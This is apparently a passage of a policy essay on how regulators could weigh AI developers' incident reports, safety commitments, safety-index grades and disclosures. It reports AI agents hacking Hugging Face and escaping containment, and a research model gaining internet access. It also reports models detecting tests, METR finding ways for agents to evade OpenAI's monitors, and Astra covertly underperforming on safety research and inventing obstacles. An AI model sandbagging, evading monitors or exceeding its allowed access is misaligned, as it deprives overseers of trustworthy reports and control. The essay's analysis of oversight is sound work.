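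A state official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) notes that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, had wanted a broader law, but the governor vetoed it.

The Institute for Law & AI explains that three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The institute thought the hack might meet some of these conditions but doubted it met them all. OpenAI had told the models to hack, though not to attack another company, so lawyers could argue whether the attack happened outside the test.

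Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same hack was reportable under the EU's AI Act, although similar incidents in future might not be. OpenAI's official record could therefore include a serious incident in the EU and none in California. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others urges California to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company originally opposed.

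A lower reporting threshold would make the records more useful, because minor incidents are common enough to count. It would also introduce the detection bias seen in customs, because some developers look harder for problems than others.

### Promises kept and promises rewritten

Commitments may be easier to judge than incidents because they are written down. In 2023, the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024, using 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before that cutoff, came last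 with 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

Wang and colleagues gave credit only for what companies had disclosed, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses against spies, for example. High scores can be misleading too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no such products.

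The scores also involved a lot of judgment. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers before the team resolved the rest. Two people answering at random would have agreed on about half. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one question out of 30, too small a difference to justify inspecting one company less than the other.

The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed two months later scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

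Safety frameworks could provide a better test if they made definite commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 frameworks with good practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best parts of all 12 would have scored 54%, so developers could have promised much more without inventing anything new. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Commitments this vague are hard to break, so a developer proves little by keeping them.

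These scores rate only the developers' written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious frameworks because they face less pressure to carry them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standard audits. Anthropic has committed to a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company follows its own procedures, not whether those procedures work.

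Even a specific promise can lead to a dispute about whether it was kept. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework to meet California's requirements that promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of releasing three models without doing this, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had assessed the models under an older framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied with the law. Until a court or regulator decides, it is unclear whether these releases should count as broken promises in OpenAI's safety record.

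Developers can also avoid breaking a promise by weakening it first. In February 2025, xAI committed in its framework to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had removed that commitment and changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately of certain dangers to "may notify". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses each of the three leading developers of walking back or working around its own commitments.

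A developer can revise a promise in good faith. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published a long explanation when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. A developer might reasonably conclude that if it paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead. But a pledge to pause matters only when pausing is difficult. If developers drop such pledges as that time approaches, their record of keeping promises covers only those that were easy to keep.

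California's law may add to the problem because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. If kept promises also earned lighter oversight, developers would have even more reason to be vague. A regulator could discourage this by keeping every version of each framework and asking developers to justify any commitment they had weakened since the first version.

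### Test results and report cards

A developer's published test results describe its models more than its own conduct. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its highest category for hacking ability. A regulator could count that against OpenAI for building such a dangerous model, or in its favor for testing the model thoroughly and publishing the result. A developer that ran fewer tests would have a cleaner record. Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test is becoming weaker evidence of good behavior in use.

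The AI Safety Index is an attempt to combine many kinds of evidence into one grade for each company. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

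A regulator should be careful about attaching consequences to these letter grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66 and OpenAI's as 2.28. On the usual US scale, 2.7 is a B− and 2.3 is a C+, so a slightly more generous panel would have raised both companies' grades. The experts chose their own weights and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the experts agreed. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, which gives companies grounds to dispute the grades, though it doesn't make them wrong.

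A single overall grade also hides differences that matter to a regulator. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, the highest grade for sharing information was a B+, while the highest for existential safety, which covers preparations for the most extreme dangers, was a D+. A company could raise its overall grade by publishing more without being any better prepared for a catastrophe.

Grades also go out of date quickly. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C didn't reflect the Hugging Face hack that the company disclosed the next month. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Either companies' safety practices can change a lot in seven months or the grades are imprecise. Either would be a reason not to base trusted status on an old grade.

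Nobody has shown that companies with better grades have fewer incidents, and this would be hard to show with only nine companies. Even if the grades were worthless and every company was equally likely to have the next serious incident, there would be a one-in-three chance that it happened at one of the three companies with failing grades.

The known incidents don't match the grades well. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's within days of it. All three were among the four companies with the best grades. They may have had more incidents because they run more capable agents, or they may watch their agents more closely and be more honest about what they find.

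### Does a confession count for or against a developer?

Whether a disclosed failure should raise or lower a regulator's trust depends partly on who would otherwise have found it. Imagine that a careful developer has a 30% chance of a serious failure in a given year and would find and report 80% of such failures. A careless developer has a 90% chance of one but would find and report only 10%. A regulator thinks a certain developer is equally likely to be either kind. Its opinion should then change as follows:

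| What the regulator learns | Chance that the developer is careful |
|---|---|
| The developer reports a failure | 73% |
| The developer reports nothing | 46% |
| An outsider discovers a failure | 25% |

The last row assumes that outsiders are equally likely to discover a failure at either kind of developer. With these invented numbers, careless developers fail three times as often, but they so rarely notice or admit their failures that a confession still counts in a developer's favor. If careless developers reported 40% of their failures instead, the chance that a developer who confessed was careful would fall to 40%. A confession therefore becomes weaker evidence of care as reporting becomes routine or compulsory. It would also be weaker evidence if careless developers, like careless polluters, confessed to trivial problems to earn trust.

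The Hugging Face hack is closest to the last row. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing details, since California's law apparently didn't require it to report the hack. But Hugging Face already knew about the break-in, so OpenAI would have taken a serious risk by staying silent. The delay also suggests that OpenAI might never have noticed a quieter escape.

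LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards led to the hack. If the allegation is true, OpenAI shouldn't escape liability just because it was open about what happened. But other developers may conclude that disclosing an incident invites a lawsuit. A government can reduce that fear by making the penalty for concealing a failure clearly larger than the penalty for the failure.

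OpenAI also paused work several times in 2026. In August, according to Fortune, it said it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. That month it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a third pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds.

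These pauses are better evidence of care than a promise to pause, because they delayed OpenAI in a close race. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, how long to wait and whether its repairs were good enough. The September failure came only two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. A regulator could give OpenAI credit for stopping and still count its repeated containment failures against it.

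OpenAI has since let outsiders gather evidence that it couldn't select in advance. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as Astra. Allowing a test like this is a better sign than a clean record, because a developer with something to hide would be less likely to agree to it.

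In November, OpenAI disclosed a problem that outsiders had little chance of finding. Its *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched programming tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company couldn't find the exact cause.

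This disclosure resembles the first row of the table. It is good evidence that OpenAI will report an embarrassing problem it could have kept to itself, but it is also evidence that OpenAI doesn't fully control a model it uses for safety research. A regulator could reasonably trust OpenAI's incident reports more, while refusing to accept safety tests that Astra had carried out unless someone else repeated them.
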